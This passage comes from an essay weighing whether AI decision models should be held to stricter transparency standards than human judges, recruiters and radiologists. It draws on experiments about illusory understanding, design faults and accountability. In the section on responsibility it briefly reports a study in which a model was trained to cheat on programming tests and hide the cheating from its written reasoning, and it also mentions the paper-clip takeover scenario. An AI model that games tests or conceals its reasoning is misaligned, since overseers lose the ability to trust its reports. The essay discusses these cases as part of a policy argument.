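| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Hiring algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Scan-reading algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

At first, people felt they understood the human much better than the algorithm, by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Among those who had tried to explain the process, the gap was 0.2 points for parole, 0.3 for the scan and 0.8 for the interview.

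Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would decide and assume that a judge does much the same. To test this with another 400 participants, they told some that ordinary people find it easy to assess a prisoner's risk, and told others that it is very difficult. Everyone then rated how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm makes the assessment, before and after trying to explain it. Among those told the task was easy, ratings fell after the explanation by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, they fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be chance. People's confidence in their own method also correlated more strongly with their confidence that they understood the judge (0.76) than with their confidence that they understood the algorithm (0.48).

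In another experiment with 400 people, some first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist or an algorithm. Without that exercise, trying to explain the process lowered ratings by 1.06 points for the radiologist and 0.51 for the algorithm. After it, ratings fell by only 0.36 for the radiologist and 0.65 for the algorithm. The exercise had removed most of the false confidence about the radiologist before people tried to explain the process.

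These experiments measured how well people thought they understood a decision, not how well they actually understood it. The participants also knew nothing about the particular judge or algorithm, and Bonezzi and colleagues warn that real information could shrink the illusion or make it worse. Some of the remaining gap for recruiters may reflect real knowledge, since many people have been to a job interview. In the studies of homes and films, observers who watched a stranger's choices could estimate that person's weights with some accuracy.

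The results are good evidence that the public's sense of the difference is unreliable. They do not show that a stricter standard for models is wrong, because people can hold a justified view for a bad reason. The false confidence could also be a reason to hold judges to a stricter standard.

### Familiar faults and new ones

Hill is willing to accept that models are as transparent as people, but argues that it would still be reasonable to ask more of them because of what might be hidden in them. People's hidden processes evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, and everyone has long experience of the results. Developers build models quickly, from different data and for different purposes, so a model may contain a hidden kind of mistake that nobody has seen before.

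Hill's most dramatic example comes from writers such as Nick Bostrom, who fear that a powerful AI might destroy humanity while pursuing a trivial goal, such as making paper clips. No human official would choose to do that, however opaque their reasoning. Hill claims only that pointing out how opaque people are doesn't answer this fear, not that the fear is correct. Discrimination is a more ordinary example. People will go on being racist in ways that investigators know how to look for, but a model may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

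Hill denies that requiring more transparency from models than from people is a double standard. If a new kind of human appeared, changing as fast as models do and perhaps as indifferent to other people's interests, Hill argues that nobody should trust them with important decisions either. The test for both people and models is how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are.

People are less uniform than Hill suggests. Slovic's stockbrokers disagreed about which measures mattered most, and the underwriters' premiums varied enormously. But Hill's point is about kinds of failure. A company knows that underwriters get tired and have favourites, and can plan for that. It would be less likely to guess that telling a model to reply with "NO other text" could make it invent a file name.

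Hill's test also distinguishes between models. A points system with three inputs is more stable than any loan officer, and anyone can read it. A language model that its developer replaces every few months is at the other extreme. The test supports extensive trials as much as transparency, since trials can also reveal strange failures. Trials are least adequate when the model will face situations nobody thought to try, or when a single failure would be catastrophic. In those cases, the owner has a strong reason to learn how the model works.

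### A crashed airliner and an unreadable feature

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, identify two situations in which an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is not enough. One is when a system goes wrong because of its design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor sent a false reading to the software that controlled the aircraft's angle, and the software pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. It would be fair to say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it, but that explanation would not have helped them.

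Design can explain human behavior too. If a neurological disorder makes a patient shout insults, the disorder explains the shouting better than any belief or desire does. But we usually can't trace a person's decision to the wiring of their brain, while engineers can often inspect a program and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control brings responsibility. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they also hold that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. If more transparency is feasible for a model, we should by default expect more from it. They mention in passing that people have a right to privacy, which machines lack.

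The Boeing software followed rules that engineers had written. A learned model has no line of code like "trust this sensor", so inspecting it may reveal much less. But many important design choices lie outside the learned part, such as what data the model receives, what it should predict and what happens if an input is missing. The fault in the hospital program was a choice of this kind, and the program's makers could have written it down without understanding the numbers inside the model.

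The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box. They imagine a neural network that looks for dogs in pictures, using 1,200 numbers that describe the colours of pixels. One of the features it relies on might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is one of those numbers. No ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this. The network may be accurate, but nobody can say what it "thinks" in a way that reliably predicts its answers. A surrogate model might offer a plausible belief, but nobody could check it against the original. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that an account of the design is the only explanation left, so such systems need a different standard from people.

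This shows that explanations based on beliefs can fail, but it doesn't show that a description of the design would be more useful. Someone whose dog the network missed learns nothing from the formula. The practical alternative is to test the network on many pictures and find out when it fails. The argument also applies less clearly to language models. Their internal features may be just as hard to read, but Mayne and colleagues found that the models' own explanations, in ordinary terms, helped others predict their answers in most subjects.

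### One fault in a million decisions

A model may decide millions of cases, so a fault in it can affect far more people than a prejudiced loan officer could. A widely used model can also take away the chance of a second opinion. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all rent the same model and give it the same information, all five will refuse 10,000 in 100,000. Real banks fall in between, because loan officers at different banks often share policies and prejudices.

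Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also reach millions. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a leader who sends troops abroad affects every soldier's family. They agree that such decisions need more transparency, but because of the stakes, not because of who decides. The principle is right, and supreme courts do usually publish long judgments, but accepting it means conceding much of what the critics want. The stakes are higher for a model that replaces a thousand loan officers than for any one of those officers, so by this reasoning the model should meet a higher standard than any of them had to.

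The other reply is that a shared fault is easier to find and correct. Zerilli and colleagues argue that biased data are generally easier to fix than human prejudice, which may persist no matter how much evidence contradicts it. A face-recognition system that fails on Asian faces needs more Asian faces in its training data. They admit that this won't work when the data record a real injustice, such as years of discriminatory policing.

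A model's errors can be numerous enough to expose a fault, but only if someone checks for them. Suppose a fault causes a wrongful refusal in one case in 1,000, and there are a million cases a year. An officer who decides 1,000 cases a year would make about one such mistake, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. A model deciding all of them would make about 1,000, enough for an auditor to see a pattern.

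| | Wrongful refusals before the fault ends |
|---|---|
| Model, corrected after three months | 250 |
| Model, never audited, replaced after ten years | 10,000 |
| A thousand officers who share the fault, retrained over ten years | Up to 10,000 |

A model therefore has this advantage only if somebody keeps the records, checks them and has the power to change the model. A correction can also introduce a new fault everywhere the model is used, so the checks have to continue.

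### Who answers for the decision?

Some critics think models should be more transparent than people because a model can't be punished, whereas a loan officer who breaks the rules can lose her job. Zerilli and colleagues answer that punishment exists to counteract bad motives, such as greed or spite. The threat of punishment is unnecessary for a machine without those motives, so in their view sanctions only bring people up to the machine's level.

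That answer leaves out the company using the model. A bank may profit from a model that uses postcodes, whether or not the model has motives of its own. A regulator can influence the bank with the threat of a fine, but has to be able to show what the model did and who approved it. Developers also now train many models by rewarding certain outputs, and these rewards can work much like bad incentives. Anwar and colleagues, for instance, trained a model to cheat on programming tests and leave the cheating out of its written reasoning. Zerilli and colleagues wrote before such models existed.

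Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can take responsibility for a process they do not understand. Koskinen argues that scientists cannot do so for opaque AI systems, and that this undermines the trust on which science depends. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that they can, and argues that Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and AI opacity. The law already makes employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes without requiring them to understand how those employees' brains work. It could make a bank liable for its model's mistakes in the same way. For that purpose, a record of who chose the model, what tests it passed and what it decided would be more useful than an explanation of its calculations.

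### Where a higher standard is justified

The double standard argument succeeds against the common demand that a model, however accurate, must reveal its inner workings before anyone may use it. It does not show that people and models should face identical requirements, because some checks are easy to run on a model but impossible to run on a person.

The case for requiring more transparency from models than from people is strongest in lending, benefits and the first stage of hiring. These decisions are numerous and similar, so a fault that affects all of them does great harm, and the model's owner can easily test for it. The information often comes in a table, so a readable model may be nearly as accurate as an opaque one. If a bank could run 100,000 test applications in an afternoon, it is no excuse for not doing so that nobody tests its loan officers this way.

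The double standard argument is stronger in medicine. If a hospital rejects a more accurate model because nobody can explain it, patients lose the benefit of that accuracy, and doctors' own judgements are often hard to explain too. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether explainability is necessary, and no trend over time. Hill's concern about unfamiliar failures still applies, but a careful trial can address much of it if the model is then used for the same job on similar patients.

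In bail, sentencing and asylum decisions, holding judges and models to the same standard could mean asking more of both. If the state owes people its reasons, it owes them whether a judge or a model decides. Zerilli and colleagues take existing practice as roughly acceptable, and Adams thinks a principle that condemned ordinary medical judgement would go too far. But people may have tolerated opaque judges mainly because there was no alternative. Nobody can inspect a judge's mind, but a court could publish statistics on each judge's decisions, or ask judges to note the points on both sides before they rule.

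The case for a much stricter standard is strongest when a model acts on its own in untested situations and could do serious harm before anyone noticed. People have some idea from long experience of what a human in that position might do, but they have no comparable experience of a new model, and a plausible explanation from the model would not make up for that lack.

When a model only gives advice and people can check the case for themselves, there is little reason to demand more transparency from it than from a human consultant. *Justifiability and AI* defends justifiability as an aim distinct from explaining a model after the fact, and that aim suits this situation. The health board can look up the bus times, question the costs and set its own weights. If Site B still scores highest, the board can defend the choice in public without knowing why the model recommended it, just as it could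 with advice from a consultant who has since retired.
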